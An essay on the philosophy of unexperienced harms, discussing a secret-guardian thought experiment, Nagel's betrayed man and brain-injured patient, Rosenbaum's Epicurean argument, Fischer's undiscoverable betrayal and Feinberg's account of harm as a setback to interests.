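# Unexperienced harms and whether one can be wronged without noticing

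## What it means to be harmed or wronged without noticing

Philosophers disagree about whether something can be bad for a person who never feels its effects or learns of it. The usual examples are everyday ones, such as a betrayal that stays secret or gossip that never reaches its target. Most of the debate belongs to the theory of well-being, which asks what makes a life go well or badly for the person living it. Some of it belongs to the theory of rights, since a person may have a complaint about how others treated him even when nobody can identify anything he lost. The question now also arises about people who might live in comfort while AI systems hold final control over human affairs.

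Suppose two adults, Alan and Ben, have lives that feel exactly the same from the inside. When Alan posts a letter, it arrives. Officials count his vote, and when he decides to close one of his shops, it closes. Ben also writes letters, votes and runs a business, but a guardian secretly interferes with all three. He opens Ben's letters and sends others in the same handwriting, swaps Ben's ballot for one of his own choosing, and overrides Ben's orders to the firm. Ben's real friends reply warmly to letters he didn't write, the firm makes money, and all of this pleases Ben exactly as much as Alan's successes please Alan. Assume that the guardian never slips and that Ben dies an old man without suspecting anything.

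Is Ben worse off than Alan? And, separately, does Ben have a complaint against the guardian?

Ben would no doubt be furious if he found out, but that doesn't settle either question in this guardian example. He never finds out, so his fury can't be what makes his life worse. Even if schemes like this tend to go wrong, this one doesn't, so that tendency doesn't settle the questions either.

The two questions can also have different answers. Suppose there is no guardian, and a string of unlikely accidents in the sorting office and the counting hall does the same thing to Ben's letters and votes. Ben still loses whatever he lost in the original story, but nobody has wronged him. Conversely, someone might think the guardian wronged Ben by opening his post, even though it did him no harm.

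### Harm, well-being and wrong

A harm is something that makes a person worse off or sets back their interests. Accounts differ over which of these they start from. Brad Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, uses the word for any subtraction from a person's well-being, and *A Simple Analysis of Harm* likewise starts from the idea that harming someone means having a bad influence on how well off they are. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, starts with interests. A person has an interest in something when he stands to gain or lose by how it turns out, and another person harms him by thwarting that interest. The two approaches mostly agree, but they can differ when a single interest is set back and the person is no worse off overall. If a pickpocket takes a gambler's money on the way to a race where the gambler would have lost it all anyway, the theft sets back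 the gambler's interest in keeping his property but arguably leaves him no worse off.

Calling someone "worse off" also requires a baseline, which is the situation with which one compares the person's actual situation. In the guardian example, Alan provides the comparison, which makes the example look easier than most real cases. Real people have no such counterpart, and philosophers dispute which baseline is the right one.

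Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, as distinct from how moral or admirable it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry illustrates the words "for the person" with a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good *for* the painting. Similarly, giving money to charity may be morally good, but whether it benefits the giver remains an open question.

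In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Chris Heathwood illustrates the difference between well-being and morality with a student called Korva, who loves meat but has come to think she should give it up. He stipulates that she is right about the moral reasons. If she gives it up, she enjoys her meals less, drifts from her friends and family, and loses some of her health. If she doesn't, she has a pleasant life and rarely thinks about the issue. Heathwood expects readers to agree that the life with meat is better for Korva, though the life without it is morally better. He holds that two other measures of a life, how meaningful it is and how much excellence it displays, can also diverge from well-being.

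Finding something pitiful about Ben's life does not show that the guardian has harmed him, though it is easy to infer one from the other. We might pity Ben for another reason. Perhaps his life has less meaning than Alan's, or shows less excellence in business, but goes just as well for him. Feinberg similarly distinguishes being a good person from being well off, and is willing to call a contented villain both evil and well off.

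Heathwood also separates what is good for someone in itself from what is good only because of what it brings. His test is to imagine the thing without its usual accompaniments. If a lottery winner immediately loses every penny in a foolish investment, for example, the win itself seems to have been worth nothing. The guardian example applies the same test to control over one's own affairs, which normally brings fewer nasty surprises, protection from people with bad intentions, and the satisfaction of having done something oneself. Ben keeps all the pleasant feelings and suffers none of the usual bad consequences of losing control, so if the guardian has still made him worse off, control (or something closely connected to it) must matter in its own right.

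A wrong is a breach of a duty owed to a particular person, who then has a complaint whether or not they are worse off. Michael Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, distinguishes wronging somebody from merely acting wrongly. Killing a woman called Sylvia to give her organs to five dying patients wrongs Sylvia, because the killer owed it to her not to do it, and the benefit to the five doesn't change that. But Thompson thinks that someone who lies in response to an unjustly intrusive question hasn't wronged the questioner, though the liar may have reason to be ashamed, since honesty requires more than justice does.

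The guardian's conduct was wrong because he broke the law on postal secrecy and committed electoral fraud, and this may give the other voters and the friends who opened forged letters a complaint. Whether Ben has a complaint of his own depends on whether the guardian owed it to Ben in particular to leave his letters alone. Most people will say that he did. But the reason can't be that Ben was upset or that the letters turned out badly, because neither happened.

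### Three ways of not noticing

An unnoticed harm is one the person does not know about, though it may make their experience poorer. An unexperienced harm makes no difference to how the person's life feels from the inside. Nearly every unexperienced harm would also have to be unnoticed, since finding out is itself an experience, but many harms can go unnoticed and still affect experience.

It is easy to confuse not feeling a harm with not knowing its cause. A. C. Grayling, in Prospect's *Grayling's question* (2008), distinguishes harms that exist only if someone feels them, such as pain, from those that can occur without the victim ever knowing, such as malicious gossip or a mistake in one's medical records. The distinction is reasonable, but the medical example covers two different cases. The mistake might lead a doctor to withhold a drug, so that the patient feels the effects without knowing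 why. Or nobody might ever open the file, so that the patient feels no effects at all.

It helps to ask what exactly the person fails to notice, and why.

Ask Philosopher's *J.S. Mill and the definition of 'harm'* (2018) describes a prankster who brushes past a man in the street and sticks an insulting note on his coat. People snigger behind the man's back as he walks home, but the note falls off on the way and he arrives in good spirits. Anyone who saw the note could have told him about it, but nobody does, and his walk feels just as it would have felt without the note. If this is a harm, it is an unexperienced one, but someone who thinks that only feelings matter will say that nothing bad happened to him. Defining unexperienced harm doesn't settle whether any such harms exist, which is the question in dispute.

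In other cases, a person's experience is poorer, but he does not know this or does not know that someone made it so. Ask a Philosopher's companion example is an examination script that an enemy secretly alters by adding the word "not" in some places and removing it in others. The candidate fails, feels the disappointment keenly, and blames herself because she does not know the cause. Allen Stairs (2008) answered a reader's question about a subtler case on AskPhilosophers. A man misses a promotion because of a colleague's gossip, which he never hears about. Nothing unpleasant need happen to him, and he may go on liking his job. But he goes without a benefit he would otherwise have enjoyed, and if the better job would have made his days more interesting, his life feels different from how it would have felt. These harms go unnoticed but still affect experience, so even a strict hedonist can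 accept them.

Some people lose the capacity to understand their own loss. Another answer on AskPhilosophers points out that someone can lose a leg in an accident without knowing it right away, whereas a person with a mental disability may never know of the disability. Besides timing, the cases can differ in whether the person is able to understand the loss when shown it. A man who has lost a leg can grasp what happened as soon as he looks down. But a retired judge might be cheerful after an illness has taken away her ability to weigh one argument against another. If her daughter explained what the illness had done, the judge might nod along, but she couldn't use the information, because the explanation is itself an argument of the sort she can no longer follow.

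The judge's case fits neither label neatly. Her afternoons no longer include working through a hard problem, so her experience has changed, even if her life is just as pleasant as before. Her loss is therefore not strictly unexperienced. A strictly unexperienced loss of this kind would require a more unusual case, such as losing a capacity that she would never have used again anyway.

Ben, as described, belongs with the man in the coat. His experience is no poorer than Alan's, and his mind is sound, so an honest postman could have explained everything to him in a minute. Matthew Turnberg, discussing John Martin Fischer's work on death in the podcast *Mortality Matters*, asks whether a victim must actually experience a harm or whether it need only be possible to experience it. Suppose that the guardian was watching every postman and would have stopped any warning before it reached Ben. Nobody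 tried to warn him, so his days go exactly as they did before, but now he could not have found out. Anyone who thinks that a harm must be at least possible to experience has to treat the two versions differently, although the guardian never stops a warning in either. It seems strange for Ben's well-being to depend on precautions that were never used.

### Three families of theories

Whether Ben is worse off depends on what well-being consists of. In 1984 Derek Parfit sorted the answers into three families, a division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes as now standard and then criticises. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain make a person's life go well or badly. Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that what he wants actually happens, whether or not he hears about it. Objective list theorists hold that several different things are good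 for people in themselves; Hooker lists pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. Hooker illustrates the differences with an amateur sleuth who spends the last five years of her life on the case of a missing child and dies wrongly believing that she has solved it. For a hedonist, her failure does not in itself make her life any worse, because she enjoyed it as much as she would have if she had been right. A desire theorist will say that she missed the thing she most wanted, and a list theorist that she missed an achievement and held a false belief about something that mattered to her. Hedonists accept the experience requirement, the claim that nothing changes a person's well-being unless it changes their experience, but so do some people who think that experience can be valuable for reasons other than pleasure.

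For a hedonist, then, Ben is exactly as well off as Alan, which settles the first question. The question about a complaint remains open, because hedonism is a theory of well-being and doesn't address it.

On a desire theory, whether the guardian has harmed Ben depends on what Ben wants. If he wants only that the shops prosper and his friends be fond of him, the guardian has given him what he wants. But as Feinberg observes, most of our interests require that we bring the result about ourselves, or at least that it come about for us. Someone who wants to write an excellent book doesn't get what he wants when another person writes one. Likewise, if Ben wants to run his own business, he has failed to do so for decades.

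The list theorist's verdict looks the most straightforward. For Hooker, a life contains autonomy to the extent that the person has a variety of important options, chooses among them according to her own values, and has reflected on those values at least once. Ben reflects and chooses according to his values, but he lacks the options, since the guardian's letter goes out whatever he writes. To decide whether something belongs on the list, Hooker imagines two lives as alike as possible except that one contains more of it, and asks which life is better for the person living it. When he applies this test to autonomy, the more autonomous life seems better to him. A hedonist who applies the same test will judge the two lives equally good, and Hooker has no further test to support his judgement.

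The test is also hard to apply to Alan and Ben because they differ in more than autonomy. Alan built up his business and Ben didn't, so they differ in achievement. Ben is wrong about nearly everything he thinks he has done, and Hooker ranks knowledge of important facts about oneself above knowledge of general truths. Ben's friendships are also doubtful, given who has been writing the letters. Someone who feels sure that Alan has the better life may be responding to any of these differences. Telling Ben the truth would remove the difference in knowledge, but it would also change how his life feels. The alternative is to give Alan an equally important false belief, for instance about who his parents were, and see whether his life still looks better than Ben's.

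## Nagel's betrayed man and contented patient

An influential argument for unexperienced harm comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay *Death* (1970). Nagel asks whether dying is bad for the person who dies, assuming that nothing comes afterwards. He thinks that if it is bad, that can only be because of what it takes away, since being dead doesn't feel like anything. One objection is that the dead can't mind having lost something. Nagel points out that this objection relies on the more general idea that what you don't know can't hurt you, which has consequences for the living too.

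Suppose a man's friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, and other people are polite to his face but despise him. If the saying is true, none of this is a misfortune for him as long as he doesn't suffer as a result. Nagel thinks it is a misfortune for him anyway. John Martin Fischer (2009), in *Our Stories*, adds that the man's friends and even his relatives meet regularly without him to run down his work and to call him a coward, a pervert and an adulterer. He never learns about the meetings, and they don't affect his experience in any other way.

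Nagel doesn't lay out his argument in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. If nothing is bad for a person unless he suffers from it, then a betrayal is not bad for a man who never suffers from it.
2. But it is bad for him. If he found out, he would be unhappy, and reasonably so, because his friends had already done something that was bad for him.
3. So something can be bad for a person who does not suffer from it.
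4. If a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant, he has suffered a severe misfortune, although he doesn't mind his condition and an ordinary infant in the same condition isn't unfortunate.
5. So whether something is bad for a person can depend on what he used to be and what he could have been, and not only on his state at the time.
6. Death deprives a person of a life that he could have gone on living and that would have been good for him.
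7. So death can be bad for the person who dies, although he never experiences being dead.

Steps 6 and 7 raise questions specific to death, such as whether a misfortune can happen to someone who no longer exists. The first five steps are about living people and don't depend on the answers to those questions.

Step 1 mentions suffering, which is narrower than experience. In *Death and the Value of Life*, Jeff McMahan separates two claims that people often confuse. The narrow claim is that an event is bad for a person only if he experiences it as bad. The wide claim, which is the experience requirement itself, is that an event is bad for a person only if it makes some difference to his experience. Someone who dies in his sleep never experiences his death as bad, but it affects his experience by ending it. McMahan thinks cases like the betrayed man's are counterexamples to both claims. The brain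 injury in step 4 can be a counterexample only to the narrow claim, because it changes the patient's experience enormously. So the case for strictly unexperienced harm rests mostly on step 2.

### Why finding out hurts

In 1970, Nagel supported step 2 only in a single parenthesis, where he suggested that if we treat betrayal as bad in its own right, we can explain why people suffer when they discover it. When he reprinted the essay in *Mortal Questions* (1979), he added that this also makes their suffering reasonable. On what he calls the natural view, people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because it was already bad, and their unhappiness is not what makes it bad.

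If a man learns in a phone call that his friends have mocked him for thirty years, it would seem odd to tell him that the call was the only bad thing to happen to him in that time. Thomas Hofweber (2026) makes a similar point about bad news in general in *Ignorance and the Harm of Death*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society. He writes that knowing about a bad thing may cause my suffering, but the bad thing itself justifies the suffering.

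A hedonist can still try to explain the man's distress without admitting that the betrayal had already made his life worse. The simplest explanation is that he now expects a worse future, since he can't rely on these friends when he is ill or short of money and will have fewer pleasant evenings with them. But this doesn't cover every case. Suppose he learns of the betrayal from old letters the day before he dies, and the friends who wrote them are already dead. He would still be upset, though he has no future with them to worry about.

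The hedonist could explain the dying man's distress as a habit. Betrayal usually leads to suffering, so it is useful to hate it, and the hatred persists in the rare cases where betrayal does no harm. Someone looking down through the glass floor of a tower feels dizzy for much the same reason. This explains why the dying man is upset, but it also implies that he is making a mistake, as the dizzy visitor is. Nagel's addition about reasonableness matters here, because few of us would tell the dying man that he has nothing to be upset about. McMahan likewise thinks that experience requirements have trouble explaining how happiness and unhappiness can be appropriate or inappropriate.

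A better reply is that distress can be reasonable because something bad has happened, even if it hasn't happened to the person who is distressed. In Hofweber's example, the relatives of a missing person learn that something terrible has happened to her, and their suffering makes sense because of what happened to *her*. So a hedonist can say that the betrayed man has good reason to be upset because his friends behaved appallingly, not because they damaged his well-being. The hedonist can add that the man has a complaint, since his friends owed him better. Fischer moves quickly between two claims he holds, that the friends have wronged the man and that something bad has happened to him, but the second doesn't obviously follow from the first.

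McMahan gives an example without wrongdoers. A man is on holiday on a remote island when his life's work collapses at home on a Friday. The news can't reach the island until Monday, and a shark kills him on Sunday. If the collapse was a misfortune for him, it wasn't because anybody treated him badly. But I doubt everyone will react to this case the same way. Suppose the man's brother says, "At least he never knew." He could mean that the collapse was bad enough without the man having to hear about it, or that it never hurt him at all.

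Nagel's explanatory argument therefore proves less than it seems to. It works well against anyone who says that betrayal matters only because finding out is painful. But to reach step 2, Nagel also needs what the man reasonably regrets to be bad *for him*. People's reactions give this some support. The dying man with the letters thinks about more than his friends' characters. He thinks that he went thirty years without the friendships he valued most, and he wishes that his own life had been different. A hedonist has to tell him that his life was just as good for him as he had believed.

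*Death does not harm the one who dies*, a defence of Epicurus, objects that this argument assumes hedonism is false, so the dispute ends in a stalemate. A committed hedonist won't give in, but a hedonist who dismisses the dying man's regret also needs a reason to trust the theory more than the regret.

Not knowing may itself be part of the harm. Hofweber's main claim is that ignorance is one of the principal harms of death. He agrees with Nagel that death harms people by depriving them of things, but he finds this uninformative, since we could describe a twisted ankle the same way, as a sum of what happened and what one missed. If he died now he would miss next week's pizza, but he doesn't believe the harm of death consists of such losses. He thinks it matters more that he would never learn the answers to questions he cares about deeply, such as how his children's lives turn out. He compares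 the dying to the parents of a missing child, who may feel some relief when searchers find the body, even though this ends any chance that the child is alive. If that relief makes sense, Hofweber argues, their ignorance must have been very bad for them.

This doesn't carry over easily to the betrayed man. The parents can't stop asking what happened, whereas he doesn't know there is anything to ask. Hofweber ties the harm to what he calls inquisitive ignorance, meaning ignorance about an issue one is invested in, and he allows that it may be better not to know what one's friends say behind one's back. Still, the betrayed man is surely invested in his friendships. Hofweber also compares a life to a story that the person helps to write, and suggests that we need to know the earlier chapters to write the next one properly. We could extend this to the betrayed man, who might make one of the mockers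 his son's godfather because of a friendship that never existed.

But the betrayed man's misfortune must include more than his ignorance, because even if he learned the truth, his friends would still have betrayed him.

### The contented patient

Hofweber considers a drug that would remove a parent's desire to know what happened to a missing child. He thinks the parent would merely stop minding the real source of the suffering, which would remain. In Nagel's second case, a brain injury does something similar on a much larger scale, leaving an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies his few remaining desires, so he is free from care. Nagel expects most people to call this a severe misfortune, primarily for the man himself and not just for his family or society.

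Nagel raises the obvious objections himself. The man is in the same condition as at three months old, except that he is bigger, and nobody pitied him then. All he now needs to be happy is a full stomach and a dry nappy. And if the intelligent adult has disappeared, it isn't clear whom we are pitying. The argument from discovery can't be used here, because nobody could explain the injury to the patient, so he can't discover it and become unhappy.

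Nagel answers that these objections wrongly assume the misfortune must lie in the man's present condition. He thinks we can easily see what is terrible if we consider the person the man was and the person he could be now. Nagel suggests that the subject of most good and bad fortune is a person identified by his history and possibilities, rather than by his state at the moment. Some ordinary misfortunes also depend on a person's history. For example, an optician can't tell from a single eye test whether someone's sight has deteriorated, because that depends on how the result compares with earlier ones. A misfortune also doesn't always need a date. Nagel remarks in a footnote that Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV, though there is no particular time at which this was so.

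This is why Nagel pities the patient and not an ordinary infant. The infant hasn't lost an adult mind, and his adult life is still ahead of him. The patient had an adult mind and would still have one if he hadn't been injured. Both things are usually true of people with such injuries, but the second can be true without the first. Suppose the injury had happened at three months and the child had never developed further. He would never have had an adult mind to lose, yet by the time he was forty most people would pity him too. So it seems that unrealised possibilities can be enough for a misfortune, even if the person never had what he is missing.

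A hedonist can agree with Nagel about the patient. Matthew Jernberg points out in *Must harms be experienced to be harmful?*, an episode of the podcast *Mortality Matters*, that the man will never again be able to follow a film or have an interesting conversation. If he has lost more pleasure than he has gained, hedonists can count the injury as a harm. To find a case where they disagree with Nagel, we have to change the example. Suppose the man was anxious and gloomy before the injury and would have stayed that way, but is now cheerful and will live just as long. A hedonist then has to say that the injury was good for him. Most people who pity Nagel's patient will probably pity this man too.

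Even so, the patient's experience is very different from what it would have been, and an experientialist who values more than pleasure can also pity him. The example challenges hedonism but not the experience requirement. By contrast, the experience of the betrayed man, and of Ben in the guardian example, stays the same.

In 1970 Nagel also mentioned some doubt about whether the injured man still exists, but he cut the remark from the later version. If the man no longer exists, the injury has in effect killed him, and the example raises all the same problems as death. If he does exist, there is somebody to pity, but the example is less like death than Nagel would want. Martha Nussbaum, quoted in Taylor Cyr's *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?*, suspects that the example is forceful partly because the damaged person is still there and is very plausibly the same man. Jernberg explains that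 Fischer simply stipulates that he is the same man. Fischer's version is the one to use for discussing harms to the living.

Jernberg agrees that the injury harms the man, but he doesn't accept that mere possibilities can make anything harmful. In his view, the misfortune is that the man loses his well-being at the moment of the injury, and the films and conversations he misses afterwards are further harms that follow from this loss. This view has the advantage of giving the misfortune a date. But the injury mainly destroys the man's capacities, and it is hard to explain why losing them is so bad without mentioning what he could have done with them.

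### The mole

If unrealised possibilities can be misfortunes, we need some limit on which ones count. Fischer observes that his failure to win the California Lottery today deprives him of certain goods but presumably isn't a misfortune. Nagel runs into the same problem with death. People generally regard Keats's death in his twenties as tragic but not Tolstoy's at 82, although both lost whatever further life they might have had. Nagel wonders whether a limitation that is normal for the species can be a misfortune. He says that blindness isn't a misfortune for a mole, and wouldn't be one for a man if human beings were naturally blind.

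This remark could exclude many people who never had some capacity. *Death does not harm the one who dies* discusses Fred Feldman's example of a girl born in a country that doesn't let girls learn to read. She spends her life raising children and doing laundry, and dies reasonably satisfied, thinking she has lived as a woman should. She never discovers that she had the talent to be a successful and happy poet. Feldman thinks something very bad happened to her, even though she never suffered from it. As he tells the story, a hedonist could agree, because she would have been happier as a poet. So suppose the two lives would have been equally pleasant.

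Whether the girl is in the same position as the mole depends on why the mole's blindness isn't a misfortune. It might be because the mole has never known anything else. In the later version of the essay, Nagel says that a mole can't appreciate vision, whereas we are already familiar with the goods that death takes from us. But familiarity can't be what matters, because then the girl, who was never familiar with reading, would have suffered no misfortune, and a government could keep women illiterate without harming them by starting early enough.

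Or perhaps the mole's blindness isn't a misfortune because blindness is normal for moles. If "normal" just means "common", this has an equally strange result, since illiteracy is normal for girls in Feldman's country and would be even more normal if the boys were illiterate too. Nagel writes about the natural condition of the human race, so he presumably means biologically normal, and the girl's illiteracy wasn't normal in that sense.

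I think the most plausible explanation is that this mole never had a sighted life open to it, whereas the girl could have learned to read if someone had taught her. This also fits best with Nagel's emphasis on possibilities. It implies that her great-granddaughters could suffer the same misfortune, even if nobody alive remembered books, as long as they could still learn to read. If people lost the biological capacity for reading after thousands of years, they would be in much the same position as the mole. Some real cases are harder to classify. A child born with a severe genetic disability belongs to a species whose members normally develop a certain capacity, but it may never have been possible for *him* to develop it.

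Nagel isn't sure that normality matters. He asks us to imagine that everyone inevitably dies after six months of physical agony. Inevitability wouldn't make the agony any less unpleasant, and he asks why a deprivation should be different. One answer is that agony is bad whatever the alternatives are, while a deprivation is bad only by comparison with an alternative, so it matters whether that alternative was available. Nagel allows that death at 80 may be a very widespread tragedy.

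### A betrayal that nobody could discover

Epicurus, whom Nagel opposes, held that good and evil require sentience. Since the dead have none, death is nothing to them. Few philosophers of death find this convincing, according to *Death is Nothing!* (2020), a dissertation that defends it. Stephen Rosenbaum gives a more careful version in *How to Be Dead and Not Care* (1986). His first premise is that nothing is bad for a person unless he *can* experience it, sooner or later. A person can experience only what begins before his death, and being dead doesn't begin before his death. So being dead isn't bad for him.

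The word "can" lets Rosenbaum grant that Nagel is right about the betrayed man. The man never experiences the betrayal, but he could have, for example by coming home early while his friends were laughing at him. So his misfortune, if it is one, is not a counterexample to Rosenbaum's premise.

Rosenbaum supports the premise by describing a deaf man and an atrocious performance of a Mozart symphony. The man can't hear it, and it has no other effect on him, so it can't be bad for him. Nor can the smell of a smouldering cigar be bad for someone born without a sense of smell. Rosenbaum thinks we can generalise from these examples to everything a person is unable to experience. But he has stipulated that the only thing wrong with the performance is the sound, which unsurprisingly does no harm to someone who can't hear. Suppose instead that the deaf man composed the symphony, and that the orchestra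 plays it so badly that an audience in a distant city decides he had no talent. He will never find out about that either. It is much less obvious that nothing bad has happened to him, and the original examples don't help us decide.

It also matters what counts as experiencing something. Rosenbaum requires only that the thing affect the person causally, and allows that someone can in a sense experience something without being aware of it, as when low-level radiation passes through his body. In that sense, the contented patient experiences his injury. Fischer, who has unpleasant experience in mind, treats the injury as a clear example of a harm that the victim can't experience. Jernberg disagrees, because a stroke is the kind of thing a person could experience, even if this patient didn't.

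Fischer has another example that avoids this dispute. The friends who betray the man are worried that he might find out, so they ask someone called White to watch over him. If one of them were about to confess, White would stop him. Nobody ever tries to tell the man, so White never has to act. Fischer adapted the idea from Harry Frankfurt's examples about free will, in which someone stands ready to control a person's decision but never needs to. The guardian's watch on the postmen works in the same way. Jernberg adds that White has to be infallible, since otherwise the man could still find out.

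As in Ben's case, an unused precaution changes nothing that actually happens to the man. If the betrayal was bad for him without White, it is hard to see how hiring White could make it harmless.

As Cyr acknowledges, this argument won't persuade someone who thought the original betrayal was harmless. It targets Rosenbaum's halfway position, that a betrayal can be bad if the victim doesn't experience it, but not if he couldn't have experienced it. An Epicurean might reply, as Cyr notes, that even with White watching, there is a living person who can have experiences, and after death there isn't. That difference may be enough to defend Epicurus's conclusion about death, but an Epicurean who relies on it has given up denying that unexperienced events can harm the living.

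*Death does not harm the one who dies* recounts a long exchange between Fischer and David Suits, who denies that White's client has been unlucky at all. Suits compares betrayal to firing a gun incautiously. Firing is risky because the shot might hit someone, and it is no longer incautious if adequate precautions make that impossible. Similarly, he thinks betrayal is bad because it causes suffering or deprives someone of better experiences, or risks doing so. Since White removed the risk, Suits concludes that there was at most an attempted betrayal, and that the man ought to be grateful to White.

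I don't find the comparison convincing. If the man somehow learned everything on his last day, it would hardly comfort him that his friends had been so careful to keep it from him. He would probably think that hiring White made it worse. *Death does not harm the one who dies* suggests how an Epicurean could explain this reaction. Research assistants, as such, do research, but any particular research assistant might have been a cook instead. Similarly, it may be part of our idea of betrayal that betrayals generally lead to harm, although a particular betrayal doesn't have to. We would then recoil from White's case because of a justified dislike of betrayals in general. This is possible, but it is the explanation from habit again, and it has the same difficulty with the thought that the man's regret would be reasonable.

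Fischer still has to explain what makes the undiscoverable betrayal bad, since he can't appeal to anything the man experiences. In 2016, he answered that people plausibly have an interest in others not damaging their reputation, whether or not they find out, and that they have no comparable interest in whether someone fires a gun that can't hit them. *Death does not harm the one who dies* objects that an unfaithful husband can betray his wife without damaging her reputation. Following Hetherington, it proposes instead that the harm consists in the falsity of beliefs that matter to the person, such as the wife's belief that her husband is faithful.

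The difference matters for Ben because the guardian's letters have not harmed his reputation, and may even have improved it, but many of his most important beliefs about his own life are false. To say that the guardian has harmed Ben, Fischer would have to find some other interest that the guardian has set back, such as Ben's interest in running his own affairs.

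## Feinberg's account of harm as a setback to interests

Feinberg worked out what it takes to have an interest of this kind, and to set one back, in *Harm and Self-Interest* (1977) and at greater length in his book *Harm to Others* (1984). He was writing for lawyers as well as philosophers, since preventing harm is one of the main aims of the law. *Taming the Beast*, Henberg's review of the 1984 book, explains why Feinberg couldn't equate harm with suffering. Some unusually sensitive people suffer from things that others are entitled to do, and damage to a man's reputation can harm him even if he doesn't know about it.

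In the 1977 essay, Feinberg takes his view of harm from orthodox legal theory. He admits he assumes it without argument, to see how well it handles difficult cases. So the essay probably won't persuade a hedonist, but it explains how someone who accepts this view can make sense of harms that nobody feels.

### Stakes and wants

Feinberg defines an interest as a stake, in the gambler's sense. Someone who bets fifty pounds on a horse gains or loses depending on how the race ends, whether or not he is watching. Feinberg concedes in a footnote that his definition is circular, since we probably need to know what an interest is before we can say what counts as gaining or losing.

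The circularity matters for the dispute about unexperienced harm because a hedonist can agree that people are worse off when they lose something in which they had a stake, yet hold that people have a stake only in how pleasant their lives are. To answer the hedonist, Feinberg has to say which stakes people actually have.

Feinberg divides interests into welfare interests and ulterior interests. Welfare interests are in things people need whatever their goals are, such as health and enough money to live on. Ulterior interests are in the goals themselves, such as writing a book, raising a family, building a dream house or advancing a cause. Welfare interests don't depend on what a person wants, so a heavy drinker who doesn't care about his liver still has an interest in its working properly. But a novelist has an interest in finishing her novel only because she wants to finish it, and she loses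 that interest if she loses the desire for good.

Wanting something, even intensely, isn't enough to create an interest in it. Feinberg thinks few football fans have an interest in their team's winning unless they have bet on the match. A sudden desire to go to the cinema doesn't create an interest either. The want has to be stable and fairly deep, and its object has to be something the person can reasonably hope for and influence by his own efforts. Without a restriction like this, a fan travelling abroad would suffer an unexperienced harm whenever his team lost.

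### Getting what one wants and feeling satisfied

The argument that a harm need not be felt depends on a distinction Feinberg takes from the moral philosopher W. D. Ross, between the fulfillment of a want and satisfaction. A want is fulfilled when the wanted thing happens, while satisfaction is the pleasant feeling people normally have when they believe it has happened.

A person can get what they want without feeling satisfied, or feel satisfied without getting it. Suppose a woman has campaigned for years to get a footpath reopened. When the council finally agrees, she may feel only tired. Or a clerk may tell her by mistake that the council has agreed, and she will be delighted even though the path is still closed. Feinberg adds that drugs or hypnosis can produce similar feelings unrelated to anything the person wanted.

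Feinberg thinks that fulfilment is what advances an interest. Most people would agree, he says, that the important thing is to get what they want, even if it brings them no joy. After an objection from Parfit, he added in a footnote that this is less clear when people expect that getting what they want will disappoint them. But he thinks everyone would agree that if people will never be able to know whether they got what they wanted, what matters is whether they did.

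He also has an argument about where satisfaction comes from. The campaigner is pleased because she believes the path is open. If she had valued an open path only as a means to feeling pleased, the news would have given her nothing to be pleased about.

This is a good argument against the idea that people want only pleasant feelings, but a hedonist need not hold that idea. The hedonist can say that the campaigner wants the path open for its own sake, but that the campaigner's life goes better only because she is delighted. Feinberg relies on the view of harm he assumed at the start to get from what the woman wants to what is good for her. Given that view, if the campaigner's ulterior interest comes only from what she wants, and she wants the path open, then the council sets back that interest by keeping it closed, whatever the clerk has told her.

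### The trespasser, the adultery and the libel

Feinberg gives three examples of living people whose interests suffer without their knowledge. In the first, a trespasser takes a single step inside the gates of an estate. Nobody sees him and he does no damage, but the owner has an interest in having the land exclusively to himself. In the second, a husband or wife has a secret affair, which invades the other's interest in being the only object of their spouse's love. In the third, someone spreads a libel about Feinberg himself among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country. They all come to despise and mock him, and he never finds out.

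He thinks the libel is the best example because it is hard to find fault with caring about one's good name. By contrast, one can doubt whether it is rational for a landowner to mind a single unseen footstep, and some critics say that a claim to a spouse's exclusive love treats another person's affections as property. The libel need not be the worst of the three harms, though, since many people would rather be mocked in a distant county than have an unfaithful spouse.

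The county is remote so that the ordinary reasons for caring about a reputation don't apply. The victim won't lose customers because of the mockery or have to face anyone who has heard it. Feinberg says that he has an interest in a good reputation as such, in addition to his interest in avoiding hurt feelings, embarrassment and loss of money. He adds "so I believe", and the caution seems appropriate, because an ambitious politician may care very much what strangers think of him and a hermit may not care at all. If the interest depends on a stable want, the same lie harms the politician but not the hermit, though both may have the same complaint against the liar.

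People can also have interests in each other. Feinberg holds that a loving parent has a stake in her child's well-being for the child's own sake, so anyone who harms the child also harms her. Suppose a man attacks her grown son on the other side of the world, and the son never mentions it. On Feinberg's account, the attacker has harmed the mother as well. This fits the way parents think, even if it may seem to count too many people as victims. Few parents would say that their child's misfortunes concern them only once they hear about them.

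### What the guardian sets back

The guardian example differs from these three because much of what Ben wants does happen. Feinberg remarks that most interests require the result to come about *by us*, or at least *for us*. Ben's interest in a comfortable old age requires only that the comfort come about for him, and he is there to enjoy it. His interest in building up a business requires that he build it up himself, and the guardian has thwarted that interest as thoroughly as a bankruptcy would have.

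Someone can want to run his own business without wanting to do everything himself. If Ben had hired a manager and given her a free hand, he would still have been running the business in the relevant sense, because he would have chosen to put her in charge and could have dismissed her. The guardian makes much the same choices a good manager might, but Ben had no part in putting him in charge.

The friendships are harder to judge. People often want to be liked for who they are, and Feinberg counts the desire for other people's affection among the wants that can support an interest. Ben's friends feel affection for him, but they believe he wrote letters that he never saw. If the guardian changed only a few dates and addresses, the friends may still be fond of Ben himself. If the guardian also invented the jokes and the sympathy, it is doubtful whether Ben has got what he wanted.

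Ben's vote may not serve any ulterior interest of his. Suppose he votes on principle for a party that would raise his taxes, and the guardian substitutes a vote for the party that would cut them. Feinberg argues that stopping someone from acting on conscience against his own interests harms him, even though it might seem to do him a favour. Any interference with a voluntary action invades the person's interest in liberty, and harms him to that extent. The harm may be very small, since one ballot seldom decides anything.

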